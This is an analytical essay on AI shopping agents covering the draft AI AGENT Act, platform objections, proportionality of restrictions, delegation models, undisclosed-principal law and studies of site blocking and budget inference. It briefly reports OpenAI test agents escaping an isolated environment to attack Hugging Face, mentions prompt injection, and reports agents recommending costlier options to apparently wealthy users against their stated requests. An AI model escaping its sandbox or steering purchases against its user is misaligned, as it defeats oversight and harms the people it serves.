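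An exception for disabled shoppers would also be narrower than equal access. But someone would have to decide who qualified, and many people would not want to prove a disability to a shop before buying a washing machine. A general right to use agents would spare them that, though a platform could provide much of the same benefit by admitting any agent that a user describes as an accessibility tool, without asking for medical evidence.

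### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

In June 2026 Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, published a draft law, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), that would require a form of equal access. It would give each user of a large platform the right to appoint an agent "on the same terms as a user". His office said in *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026) that dominant platforms could otherwise restrict rival agents or steer users towards their own products.

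The duty would apply only to consumer-facing services with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year, so a small appliance shop could still turn agents away. The covered services would include retail, social media, personal finance and AI. A marketplace above the threshold would have to maintain an interface through which Maya's agent could manage her purchases and account. If the marketplace had its own agent, it would have to offer competing agents a functionally equivalent version of the interface.

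An agent would qualify only if Maya had expressly authorised it to act within a limited scope and could revoke that authority. Its provider would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The definition of a provider includes people who run an agent only for themselves, so a hobbyist using OpenClaw would apparently have to register too.

The draft also gives agents duties that the user cannot waive. An agent must act with reasonable care, follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, and keep records of what it does. It may not benefit at the user's expense or use the user's data for advertising. These duties partly address the worry about the provider's private benefit. But the draft defines "user data" as information linked to a particular person, so the ban on secondary uses would not stop a provider from keeping the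 marketplace's prices and stock levels.

Although the draft refers to "the same terms", it allows some different treatment. A platform could charge for heavy use if the fee was reasonably proportional to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access. It could also set security standards and reject agents that failed them, but it would have to explain the refusal to the provider and the FTC and allow time, provisionally 14 days, to fix the problem. It could keep the agent out in the meantime. The provider could appeal to the FTC, which could order access if the refusal was arbitrary or unsupported. An agent would get no greater access than its user has.

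The bill would give registered agents nearly equal access to the largest platforms. It would not make them the legal equals of human buyers, because people like Maya do not have to register with a federal agency before shopping, keep records, or buy prudently.

The bill may also not cover some of the agents now in dispute. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), agents would enter through a separate "door" under the bill, which does not address software that controls the user's own browser and interacts with a platform as if it were the user. Perplexity's agent works in roughly that way. A platform could comply by building the new interface and still try to block browser agents, unless the FTC or a court read the duty more broadly.

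### The platforms' case against the bill

A large retailer could make a serious case against the bill. It would probably emphasise security, liability and the loss of advertising, three problems that Davis Wright Tremaine's analysis identifies without taking a side.

On the day Warner introduced the bill, OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part. They were not shopping agents, but the incident shows that even a leading provider can lose control of its software. Under the June draft, a provider might register by vouching for itself, and the FTC or a certification body would then have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration. A retailer could reasonably object to admitting an agent before anyone independent had examined it. The platform's power to set security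 standards reduces this risk, but the platform might have to defend each refusal before the FTC.

Liability is the retailer's best objection. An agent might misunderstand a request, or a hidden instruction on a web page might trick it into buying something, an attack known as prompt injection. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill has no rule for who pays when an authenticated agent acts without authority, or for when an agent can bind its user at all. A marketplace would have to do business with Maya's agent without knowing whether it could make her pay for seven machines. The draft would have federal agencies form a working group on fraud, misuse and honest mistakes by agents, but the group's proposals could take years to become law. Congress could answer the objection by settling liability in the same bill.

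Lost advertising income is harder to resolve. An agent that must serve its user's interests may ignore sponsored listings, so a platform could lose income each time it admitted one as the law required. The draft bill ties fees to the cost, complexity and risk "of providing such access". The more natural reading covers only what the platform spends on admitting agents, though a platform would argue that lost advertising is also a cost. A retailer with its own sales could probably absorb the loss. A free social network would have a stronger complaint, but the bill applies the same fee rule to both.

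Warner introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) on 21 July as S. 5051. The official record lists him as the only sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. There was no sign of a committee vote by early December. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and a member will have to introduce it again in the new Congress. Around the start of October, a Republican objection in the Senate blocked another AI bill that Warner was pushing, as Belmore reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026).

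## Different terms for agents: which differences justify them

Even Warner's bill, which comes close to equal access, would let platforms charge agents for heavy use and reject unsafe ones. Most people who favour access for agents accept such exceptions, but it is harder to decide which ones are fair.

The principle that we should treat like cases alike is usually credited to Aristotle. It settles little by itself, because any two buyers are alike in some ways and different in others. A difference justifies different treatment only if it bears on the purpose of the rule. A shop has good reason to ask for proof of age before it sells whisky, but not before it sells a washing machine. Similarly, a seller has no reason to charge Maya's agent more just because it is software. The seller would have to point to something the agent does, such as loading too many pages or taking more than its share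 of a scarce product.

### Speed, numbers and scarce tickets

The best-known American law against machine buyers is the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016. Congress passed it because resellers were using software to buy up concert tickets as soon as they went on sale. The Act forbids anyone to bypass a technical control that a ticket seller uses to enforce a posted purchase limit or the order in which people buy. It also forbids selling tickets obtained this way if the reseller took part or should have known. It covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people, and the FTC and state attorneys general enforce it.

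The Act applies the same rule to people and software, and despite its name, its prohibition does not mention bots. A reseller who types in 50 false names by hand to beat a four-ticket limit breaks the law, while a program that buys two tickets without getting around any control does not. A well-meaning agent like Maya's might still break the Act if it solved a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to show that a visitor is human) to keep its place in a ticket queue, even if it bought only two seats.

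The FTC first enforced the BOTS Act in January 2021, when it settled with three groups of ticket brokers in New York. It alleged that they had bought more than 150,000 tickets using automated software, hidden internet addresses and hundreds of invented accounts. The settlements set penalties of about $31 million, but the brokers had to pay only $3.7 million because they could not afford the rest. In August 2025 the FTC sued another broker, Key Investment Group, alleging that it had used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert with a six-ticket limit. The company denied using bots. A month later, the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, alleging among other things that they had knowingly let brokers exceed ticket limits.

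The complaint in each case was that one buyer had posed as many. Maya's agent would not be doing that if it bought two tickets through her own account. Its speed might still be unfair to a fan who fills in the form by hand. But a ticket seller can remove the advantage of speed, for people and software alike, by drawing lots among everyone who signs up before the sale, provided that each person can enter only once.

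Extra traffic costs a seller money even when nothing is scarce. Pattison and colleagues describe widespread reports of sharply increased traffic after AI crawlers such as PerplexityBot began to ignore websites' requests not to crawl them. These reports are weak evidence about Maya's agent, because a crawler that copies a whole site loads far more pages than an agent looking for one washing machine. But shopping agents probably do load more pages than people. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026), which covers 7,000 shopping sessions with five language models, found that agents searched more extensively than human consumers.

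A rough calculation suggests that agents still put little extra load on sellers' servers. Agents placed about one order in 6,150 on Black Friday. If they had loaded 20 times as many pages per order as people did (an invented figure), they would have added about 0.3% to the pages that buyers loaded. The true figure would be higher if many agents compared products without ordering, and it will grow as more people use agents. A seller can check its own server records before deciding it has a problem.

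Large numbers of agents could also affect a market through what they buy, because they may all run on the same model and so make less varied choices than human shoppers do.

### How agents choose

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to test how agents choose. Each page showed eight Amazon listings for one type of product, such as toothpaste or washing machines, in two rows of four. The researchers asked the agent to pick a good product for a typical person. They generated about 4,000 pages for each of three models and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels, so they could attribute differences in the agents' choices to differences in the pages.

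They then fitted a standard statistical model, which gives each product a score:

score = position effect + label effect + b × ln(price) + c × rating + d × ln(number of reviews) + the product's own appeal

The agent picks a product with probability exp(score) divided by the sum of exp(score) for all eight products. The price coefficient b was about −1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 and −2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a 1% rise in the price of a product with a small market share would reduce its sales by roughly 1.6% or 2.2%. Allouah and colleagues note that estimates for human shoppers are broadly similar.

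A product's position had a large effect on whether the agents chose it. If all eight products had been identical, Claude Sonnet 4 would have picked the one in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time and each of the two in the middle of the top row about a quarter of the time. GPT-4.1 preferred the left-hand column, and Gemini tended to prefer products on the right. With Claude or GPT-4.1 as the buyer, a seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double its price without losing sales. Telling the agents to ignore position did not reduce the effect much.

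A "Sponsored" label reduced a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%, depending on the model. An "Overall Pick" label, which signals the platform's endorsement, raised it from 10% to between 19.9% and 42.6%. Although the agents penalized the "Sponsored" label, they favored the prominent position that advertisers pay for. A marketplace could therefore still sell places in its top row, which complicates the argument that agents destroy advertising revenue.

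The models also differed in what they chose. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25% of the time. Some brands of stapler never sold. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from preferring the bottom row to preferring the top row. A small manufacturer could lose much of its trade because of an update to software it does not control.

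All three models are now old, and newer tests suggest that position may matter less. In an August 2026 study, Wadi and Ma found that agents, like people, were less likely to inspect listings lower on the page, but the effect was smaller for agents. Position influenced the agents' final choices mainly when the models used little reasoning effort. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a song-choice experiment, where most models had little position bias and people had more.

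Other tests are less reassuring. MIT Media Lab ran 17 models through more than 80,000 shopping trials and found that the order of the products strongly influenced what agents chose, as did ratings, prices and psychological nudges. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes a shopping agent that picked the first product in 56.3% of trials, though the study included older models such as GPT-4o. Even if some current agents still have position bias, it is a poor reason to treat them differently from people, who have it too.

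Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, studied what happens when both buyers and sellers use agents. In one version of their simulation at Microsoft, 100 customers wanted particular dishes and amenities from 300 Mexican restaurants. Each customer's agent searched for restaurants, exchanged messages with their agents and paid for an order. The researchers measured the customer's benefit as:

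utility = value × fit − price

Fit was 1 if the order met every requirement and 0 otherwise. If a customer wanted outdoor seating and the agent bought a cheap meal from a restaurant without it, the customer was therefore worse off than if the agent had bought nothing.

When a perfect search gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With ordinary keyword search, increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few restaurants however many they saw. They also tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast reply worth 10 to 30 times as much to a restaurant as a better offer.

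As of early December 2026, no one appears to have repeated the experiment with newer models. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning in the test with more search results, so current agents may do better. A marketplace with the same problem could collect offers for a minute and show them all at once, so that the fastest seller wouldn't win by default.

A more capable model does not necessarily serve its user better. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay et al., 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, as personal agents with access to invented users' profiles and emails. The users made identical requests, such as for a flight to Chicago, and every agent chose from the same list at the same prices. Eight models consistently recommended more expensive options to users who appeared wealthy. The effect was largest for Claude Opus 4.8, whose recommended flights cost $198 more on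 average for wealthy users than for poor ones. One user asked for the most affordable fare, and the agent recommended a $601 business-class seat although a $91 ticket was available. Blocking the agents' access to financial information removed most of the difference.

These faults mostly harm the buyer. If Maya's agent pays $650 for a washing machine when an equally good one costs $590, the seller of the more expensive machine loses nothing and has no reason to add a surcharge. The faults are a better argument for imposing duties on agent providers, as Warner's bill would. A seller does have a legitimate complaint if agents choose so badly that their users return more goods, but it could cover that cost with a return fee that applies equally to people who order the wrong machine themselves.

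### How sellers adapt

Sellers will change their listings and prices in response to shopping agents. Allouah and colleagues asked an AI system to rewrite product descriptions to appeal more to an AI buyer, without inventing any features. On average, the product's market share rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model was buying. Three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but one phone cover gained 23.6 points. Human shoppers in the same shop would also see the descriptions written to persuade AI buyers.

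Economists' more serious worry is that agents could make shopping more expensive for people who don't use them. Suppose a company advertises a low price and makes its profit from fees that careful customers can avoid. The customers who pay the fees subsidise those who avoid them. If agents make the fees easy to avoid, the company may raise its advertised price, and people without agents will pay both the higher price and the fees.

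Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, tested this worry in a simulated car-rental market in which language models played the renters, their assistants and six sellers. The sellers charged about $70 a day for a car that cost them $80, and made up the difference with two fees. Renters could avoid one fee only by refuelling the car themselves. The other was for an extra already ticked on the booking form, which an assistant could cancel online. Huang and Xiao gave assistants to half of the 200 renters in each market. They compared the results with those from the same market without assistants, and from a version in which sellers could not change their terms.

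Renters with assistants saved an average of $13.70 a day when sellers could not react, and $8.70 after sellers adapted. About $3.70 of the $8.70 came from getting a car at all, because without assistants these renters had failed to complete a booking about one day in seven and had taken taxis instead.

Renters without assistants paid about 40 cents more a day, an amount too small to distinguish from zero. Sellers raised their daily rate by $4.40 but also reduced their fees, and when a seller drops a fee, no renter pays it. A simpler simulation with programmed renters and sellers had predicted that unassisted renters would pay $3.60 more. In another version, a different family of models played every role, sellers mostly dropped the fees, and unassisted renters paid $4.70 less. Huang and Xiao conclude that the sellers' policy on fees, rather than the assistants, determines who pays.

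The main simulation used 2026 models, but fairly small ones that anyone can download, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. Its renters were also very unrealistic. They read the contract on more than 80% of days, whereas at most 1% of real shoppers open one, according to research that Huang and Xiao cite. The dollar amounts are therefore a poor guide to real car rentals. The simulation does show that harm to other buyers is not inevitable, so a platform that defended an agent surcharge as protection for them would need evidence from its own market.

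Sellers in the simulation did not know which renters had assistants, so they could not charge those renters a different price. A real seller that could recognise agents might keep its hidden fees for people only and charge agents a higher advertised price. It might also set prices by model. In the tests by Allouah and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash was more sensitive to price than Claude Sonnet 4, so a seller would have reason to quote a higher price to an agent running on Claude.

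A seller can also disadvantage agents with a rule that applies to everyone, such as accepting cancellations only by phone. In the simulation, assistants with permission to cancel the extra raised the share of renters who cancelled it on time from 36% to 97%. When a seller accepted cancellations only by phone, the share was at most 13%.

### Testing four rules for proportionality

Courts in Europe often assess whether a restriction is proportionate. The restriction must be suited to a legitimate aim and necessary, meaning that no milder measure would work as well. Its burden must also not outweigh its benefit. Pattison and colleagues would place similar limits on platforms. Private sellers do not generally have to meet such a standard today, but a legislature could require it of large platforms, and it is a useful way to compare rules.

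A *purchase cap* is easy to justify when a product is scarce. A limit of two concert tickets per person spreads the tickets among more fans, and no milder rule would obviously do the same. The cap should count principals rather than agents. Otherwise Maya could send five agents and buy ten tickets, or a provider that shopped for thousands of people could buy only two.

A cap that applied only to agents would be harder to defend for washing machines, which are not scarce. If the marketplace wants to prevent mistakes such as the order for seven machines, it could ask Maya to confirm any large order. That would protect the seller and still let her agent buy for a block of flats if she really owned one.

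A *request limit* restricts how many pages a visitor can load in a given time. It protects servers without affecting most users, and it leaves the agent free to shop. Stock exchanges impose comparable limits on automated traders. If the marketplace treated all traffic from one provider's data centre as a single visitor, however, other people's agents could use up the allowance before Maya's agent arrived. A separate limit for each customer's account would avoid this. The marketplace should also base the limit on what its servers can handle, because restricting agents to human reading speed would remove much of their benefit without protecting anything.

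Whether a *higher price for agents* is proportionate depends on its purpose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Maya's agent loads enough extra pages to cost the marketplace four cents. A four-cent charge would recover that cost, so a $10 fee on each purchase would be unnecessary. That flat fee would also charge an agent that loaded ten pages as much as one that loaded a thousand. A fee for each page above a free allowance would be fairer and give providers a reason to build efficient agents.

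A marketplace might instead want the fee to replace lost advertising income. That is a legitimate aim, but the marketplace should first show that it has lost income, since sellers will still pay for the top row if agents still prefer products there. A fee meant to push shoppers towards the marketplace's own agent would not have a legitimate aim, because protecting a product from competition does not justify restricting customers.

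A *total ban* can prevent almost any harm that agents cause, but it usually fails the test of necessity because caps, request limits and security requirements can deal with most of the same problems. A temporary ban may be proportionate while an agent is leaking customers' data or the site is failing under heavy traffic.

Small sellers have a better case for a lasting ban. Pattison and colleagues point out that Cloudflare, which protects websites, offers a free tool for blocking agents. Telling good agents from bad ones, however, takes staff and software that a small appliance shop may not have. Its customers can also go elsewhere more easily than customers of a dominant marketplace, so a ban harms them less. This justification will weaken if cheap tools for checking agents become common.

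### A model of who should control delegation

A proportionality test needs someone to judge how risky an agent is. A platform may benefit from exaggerating the risk, and an agent provider from playing it down. Zhang and Xu model what happens when either side has the final say.

The model has three parties: the user, the agent provider and the platform. Maya and the provider invest in the agent, and the marketplace invests in its payment and fraud-detection systems. Each investment would be worth much less outside this relationship. If the three investments are u, a and p, the surplus they create together is:

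V = B × u^x × a^y × p^z

B sets the overall scale, and the exponents x, y and z measure how much each party's investment contributes. The exponents add up to less than one, so doubling all three investments less than doubles the surplus. The investments also reinforce one another, so a good agent creates more value on a reliable marketplace than on an unreliable one.

Agents can cause harm as well, through fraud, leaks of personal data or overloaded servers. Zhang and Xu write the expected cost as:

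K = r / (1 + s × a)

Here r is the risk if the provider invests nothing, and s measures how well its investment reduces that risk. The net surplus is V − K.

The parties bargain over this surplus only after they have invested. Zhang and Xu assume that each receives its Shapley value, a concept from game theory. To calculate it, one imagines the parties joining the deal one at a time and averages what each adds over every possible order. The provider's share comes to:

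provider's share = 1/6 × [2(V − K) + UA + AP − 2UP]

UA is the value the user and the agent provider could create without the platform's cooperation. AP and UP are the values the other two pairs could create.

The legal rule affects UA. Under platform control, the marketplace can block the agent if bargaining fails, so UA is zero. Under user control, Maya has a protected right to keep using the agent, so UA is positive and grows as she and the provider invest more. Maya and the provider then keep more of the return on each extra dollar, so they invest more than under platform control, where the hold-up problem discourages them.

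User control does not solve the safety problem. If the provider reduces expected harm by a dollar, net surplus rises by a dollar, but the provider's share rises by only a third of that. It will therefore spend too little on safety and leave the remaining risk to others.

An example with invented numbers shows both problems. Suppose the net surplus is $102, Maya and the platform could create $60 without the agent, and the provider and platform could create $30 without Maya. If Maya has a protected right, she and the provider could create $12 without the platform. The provider can spend $7 to adapt its agent to the marketplace, which would raise the net surplus from $102 to $120 and the protected value from $12 to $24.

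| | Platform control | User control |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's share without the adaptation | $19 | $21 |
| Provider's share with the adaptation | $25 | $29 |
| Gain from spending $7 | $6 | $8 |

The provider makes the adaptation only under user control, even though the adaptation would cost $7 and create $18 of value under either rule. Suppose the provider could also spend $5 on security to reduce expected harm by $12. The provider's share would rise by only $4, so it would not spend the money under either rule.

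Zhang and Xu's third regime, certified delegation, makes the protected right conditional on safety. If the provider had to do the security work to qualify, it could spend $12 on both improvements and receive a share of $33, leaving it with $21. Without a certificate, its best option would be to do neither and keep $19. It would choose to qualify, and the total surplus after these costs would be $120, compared with $113 under user control and $102 under platform control. However, a certification fee of more than $2 would make the provider give up on the certificate. (In the actual model, a single investment improves both performance and safety. The example separates them to show the two effects.)

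Some features of the model favour protected delegation. In the example, Maya's protected right reduces the platform's share from $55 to $47 once the provider has adapted the agent, but in the model such a right does not reduce the platform's return on an extra dollar of its own investment. The model therefore leaves out much of the worry about investment that the Supreme Court raised in *Trinko*. It also subtracts the cost of harm only when all three parties cooperate, so it treats an agent working without the platform's cooperation as harmless, although fraud and overload might be hardest to control then.

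### Who sets the standard?

Under certified delegation, a certifier sets a maximum acceptable risk, T. An agent qualifies if K is no greater than T. Rearranging the formula for K gives the minimum investment the provider must make:

a = (r/T − 1) / s

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent with no safety investment would cause $15 of expected harm per user, s is 2 and the certifier allows $3 of harm. The provider must invest (15/3 − 1)/2, or 2 units. If the certifier halves the permitted harm to $1.50, the requirement rises to 4.5 units. Each further reduction in risk requires more investment than the last, so providers could decide not to apply if the standard is very strict. Platforms could then exclude their agents as before. A very lax standard would have nearly the same effect as user control.

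Under the values assumed in Zhang and Xu's simulations, certification did better than both alternatives only for standards within about 17% of the range tested. The best certified regime beat both alternatives in 13 of 14 variations on the model. The best standard required more investment than providers would choose to make on their own, which suggests that certification might need subsidies or lower access fees. A regulator could not use these illustrative results to decide where to set the standard.

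In practice, a certifier could not measure risk as a single number. Zhang and Xu suggest checking whether an agent respects request limits, collects only the data it needs, keeps reliable records and stops when its user withdraws permission. The certificate would depend on the task, so an agent certified to compare washing machines would not automatically be allowed to pay for one. Certifiers will also make mistakes. One that wants to be very sure an agent is safe must in effect set a stricter standard, and will then reject more agents that deserved to pass.

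The platform could certify agents. It knows its own systems and how people abuse them, but it may have its own agent to protect. Amazon, for example, would be deciding whether to admit rivals to Alexa for Shopping. A government agency would have less reason to favour one company, but might update its rules too slowly. Zhang and Xu see advantages in independent auditors working under public oversight, especially where the platform competes with the agents. Platforms might still run the checks for low-risk uses where they have little reason to exclude anyone.

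Companies can also influence the independent auditors they deal with. If providers choose and pay their auditors, an auditor that fails too many agents may lose business. Large providers could press for requirements that new competitors cannot afford. A hobbyist running OpenClaw at home might never obtain a certificate, even for an agent that buys only one household's groceries. Zhang and Xu would require published standards, reasons for each refusal and a right of appeal. Having a public body assign the auditors and setting fees that rise with the number of users would also help.

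Certificates would need frequent renewal. An ordinary model update changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's preferences, and an update could just as easily change how an agent handles a spending limit or a malicious web page. Without further review, a certificate could soon be out of date, but requiring a full review for every update might lead providers to delay security fixes. A certifier could run a short set of automatic tests after each update, save the full review for major changes, and suspend the certificate if the agent failed.

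## Requiring agents to say what they are and for whom they act

A safety certificate is useful to a seller only if the seller can tell which agent holds it, so certified delegation needs some form of principal disclosure. Principal disclosure covers several facts, and a law could require agents to disclose only some of them.

### Four facts an agent could disclose

Maya's agent could disclose that it is software. The marketplace could then apply its request limits, check an unusual order more closely, or send the agent to an interface built for programs. It could also refuse the agent, charge it more or show it different products.

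If the agent named its provider, the marketplace could check the provider's certificate, report a fault, and block one careless company instead of every agent. But the provider's name may also reveal which model is shopping, and some models are less sensitive to price than others. A hobbyist who runs OpenClaw at home is her own provider, so naming the provider would also name the principal.

Naming Maya herself would help the marketplace enforce a limit of two tickets per person, warn her if her washing machine was a fire risk, or pursue her for an unpaid bill. It would also let the marketplace link her agent's visit to everything else it knows about her and set prices accordingly.

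Finally, the agent could disclose its instructions, which are to buy one washing machine for at most $700. A marketplace with this information could reject an order for seven machines, and if it accepted the order, it could hardly claim later to have believed that Maya wanted them. But a seller that knows she will pay up to $700 has less reason to sell her a machine for $590.

Sellers learn some of these facts even without a disclosure rule. Delivering a washing machine requires an address, and a card payment usually includes a name. A disclosure rule therefore makes more difference while an agent is browsing or negotiating, and for purchases that need no physical delivery, such as tickets and downloads.

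### The common law of hidden principals

Human agents have long been able to conceal whom they are buying for. *Undisclosed Principal* (2025), a teaching note in an online casebook, sets out the American rules on when the agent is liable on the contract. If the seller knows who the principal is, the agent is usually not liable. If the seller knows there is a principal but not who it is, the agent usually is liable. If the seller thinks the agent is buying for herself, she is liable as a party to the contract.

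The undisclosed principal can also enforce the contract. legalguide.ie's *Principal & Third Party* quotes a 2016 English judgment, *The Magellan Spirit*, that repeats the standard summary of the rules. Both the agent and the undisclosed principal may sue and be sued on a contract that the agent had actual authority to make. The seller can use any defence against the principal that it had against the agent. The principal can neither sue nor be sued if the contract or its circumstances show that the seller was dealing with the agent alone.

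Mr Justice Leggatt, who gave that judgment, admitted that the doctrine fits badly with the objective approach to contracts, since it gives a seller rights and duties towards someone it has never heard of. Dempster, in *The Undisclosed Principal Doctrine*, also calls it anomalous and examines several proposed explanations, including that it is a primitive form of assignment (the transfer of contractual rights). Rasmusen (2004) offers an economic explanation based on who could have avoided the problem most cheaply. That reasoning supports holding the principal to the deal when she chose the agent and could have given it clearer instructions.

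A principal can lose a defence by concealing that an agent is acting for them. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an undisclosed principal may not rely on private instructions that gave the agent less authority than a seller would reasonably have assumed. Suppose Maya sends a friend to buy a washing machine in the friend's own name and privately tells her not to buy a service plan. If the friend buys one anyway, Maya probably has to pay for it.

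All these rules assume that the agent is a person who can pay damages. If Maya's AI agent concealed her identity and the payment failed, the seller would have to find Maya or bring a claim against the provider. The case for disclosure is therefore stronger for software than for human agents, at least where the seller might need to sue. A seller that is paid before it ships the machine rarely needs to sue, although a later chargeback could change that.

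The common law also suggests a way to keep users anonymous. Their provider could promise to pay whatever they owe, which would put it in roughly the position of a human agent who hides her principal. The seller would then have someone to sue without needing Maya's name. Providers would presumably charge for taking on that risk.

### *Said v. Butt* with an AI agent

Some sellers care who the buyer is for reasons other than payment. In *Said v. Butt* (1920), a theatre critic named Said was in a dispute with Butt, the managing director of a London theatre. The theatre had twice refused to sell Said a ticket, so he had a friend buy one without mentioning him. When Said arrived for the performance, Butt had him turned away. Said sued and lost. Mr Justice McCardie held that the theatre had been mistaken about whom it was contracting with, and that an undisclosed principal cannot become a party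 to a contract with such a strong personal element.

English courts have not let every seller get out of a sale in this way. In *Dyster v. Randall* (1926), which legalguide.ie also summarises, Dyster used an agent to buy land from an owner who would never knowingly have sold to him. The court enforced the sale because the buyer's identity was not material to an ordinary sale of land. The agent had also kept quiet rather than lied. In *Archer v. Stone* (1898), by contrast, a court refused to enforce a land sale because the buyer had falsely denied acting for a particular person.

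Suppose Said sends an AI agent instead of his friend. If the agent books through an account in his name, it has hidden nothing. The theatre had his name at checkout and could have checked it against a list of barred customers, so it would struggle to argue that it was mistaken about the buyer. It would do better to rely on a term in its conditions of sale.

If an AI agent books under an invented name, the reasoning depends on whether the court treats the software as an agent or a tool. A court that applied agency law by analogy could follow McCardie and exclude Said from the contract. But in 1920 Said's friend could have been the buyer instead. Software cannot be a buyer, so without Said there would be no contract, and the theatre would have to refund the ticket.

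Under the tool theory, Said bought the ticket himself under a false name. English courts have held that a seller who deals at a distance with a buyer using an invented name can still have a contract with that buyer, but may cancel it for fraud. Said would probably miss the play under either theory if someone recognised him at the door.

The theatre has a fair claim to know that a ticket is for Said, but this does not mean that every agent should have to name its principal to every seller. The theatre could print the buyer's name on each ticket, or ask agents to confirm that they are not buying for anyone it has barred. An agent otherwise free to stay silent would have to answer that question truthfully or go without the ticket.

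A general duty to name the principal would also help sellers with worse motives. In *Nash v. Dix* (1898), the owners of a Congregational chapel had refused to sell it to a committee of Roman Catholics. Nash then agreed to buy it, planning to resell it to the committee for £100 more. The owners tried to back out, but the judge held that their reluctance to sell to the Catholics' agent made no difference if Nash was buying on his own account. An agent provider that bought goods in its own name and resold them to its users could rely on similar reasoning, but it would then be the buyer and owe the price.

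### What happens to agents that identify themselves

Pattison and colleagues want agents to identify themselves because a platform cannot otherwise tell Maya's agent from an unauthorised scraper. They also want platforms to publish which agents they admit, which they block and why. At present, an agent that identifies itself can lose access as a result, often without a published explanation.

*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers requested each web page 18 times within a minute or two. Three requests carried the label of an ordinary Chrome browser. The other 15 each carried a different label, including those of well-known AI agents, search engines and an invented research bot. The connection and the software stayed the same, so any consistent difference in the response was almost certainly due to the label. The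 researchers counted a refusal only if the site had answered all three Chrome requests.

They began with a list of the 10,000 most popular web domains and obtained usable results for 4,705 distinct sites. The sites refused requests labelled as ChatGPT's agent 21.2% of the time, Perplexity's 20.3% and Claude's 17.7%. They refused the invented bot only 5.7% of the time and a Firefox browser 0.5%. Shops refused requests labelled as users' AI agents more often than average, about 29% of the time, and travel sites refused them about 37% of the time.

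The method seems reliable. The researchers used one of the Chrome requests as a check, and the system wrongly recorded a refusal on 0.2% of sites and an altered page on 0.9%. In a separate test with deliberately altered pages, it detected 97% of the changes. Four to five days later, the researchers repeated the AI-labelled requests that sites had refused, and 98.6% failed again.

Most sites had not announced these refusals. A site can use a public file called robots.txt to list what automated visitors should leave alone, but 88% of the refusals of users' agents came from sites whose file did not exclude them. Site owners may not always have refused the agents deliberately. Cloudflare and Akamai, which handle traffic for other companies' websites, served 49% of the sites and accounted for 75% of the refusals.

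Refusals were less common than one site in five from a home internet connection, at 13% to 16% for users' agents, and among less popular sites, at 8% to 11%. The researchers tested only whether sites let them read home pages and a few others, and they avoided logins and shopping carts. An agent might therefore be refused more or less often when trying to buy something.

More importantly, the sites could not verify the labels. Chen and colleagues therefore asked Anthropic's real web-reading tool, which connects from internet addresses that the company publishes, to load 180 of the pages that had refused their imitation. The tool loaded 77% of them and declined to load another 14%, while the sites blocked only 2%. Many sites seem to have refused the imitation because its label was unverified, more than because it named Claude.

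This puts a provider without a recognised address at a disadvantage if it labels its agent. On the university connection where the researchers did most of their testing, 61% of the refusals of AI-labelled requests were due to the label alone. An honest new company would lose access that a less honest competitor kept, and its users might well conclude that the competitor's agent was better. Perplexity had a similar reason not to give Comet's Assistant its own label. A law that required a label but gave sellers no way to check it would mostly burden the companies that obeyed.

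Disclosure also lets a site show agents different content from what it shows people. This was rare in the study. Only four sites had text addressed to AI systems that a browser did not receive. One was a major news publisher whose pages for AI agents included a bank's sponsored copy that human readers never saw. The method could not detect every change in price, so the study does not show how often shops quote agents a different price.

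### What sellers can infer without a name

An agent that conceals Maya's name can still reveal a lot about her through the way it shops. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) tested how well a seller could infer the most a buyer would pay. In 720 simulated conversations, an AI agent shopped for wireless headphones from an AI sales assistant, and a third AI system then estimated the buyer's limit from the transcript.

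In half of the conversations, the buying agent had a description of its user but no budget. The researchers had written six descriptions to match spending limits between $50 and $500. One described a graduate student for whom "every dollar matters", and another described an audiophile with an expensive stereo at home. In the other half of the conversations, the agent had only a spending limit, with strict instructions to keep it secret.

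Agents with a description revealed far more about their limits than agents with a secret number. When the intended limit rose by a dollar, the estimate rose by a dollar on average for agents with a description, but by only 21 cents for agents with a secret number. The average error was $48 with descriptions and $92 with numbers. Relative to the intended limit, the estimate was least accurate for the graduate student, whose $50 limit was estimated at $88.

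Removing every mention of jobs, possessions and money troubles from the finished transcripts hardly helped, as the estimate still rose by 93 cents for each dollar. The student's agent questioned whether better headphones were worth another $40, while the audiophile's agent asked about sound formats and raised no concern about the price. An agent that represents its user well will tend to behave this way, so Alavi and Nozari doubt that telling it to be discreet can solve the problem. They suggest putting an anonymising intermediary between buyer and seller, rotating users' profiles, or pooling data from many users, all of which would make the agent's shopping less personal.

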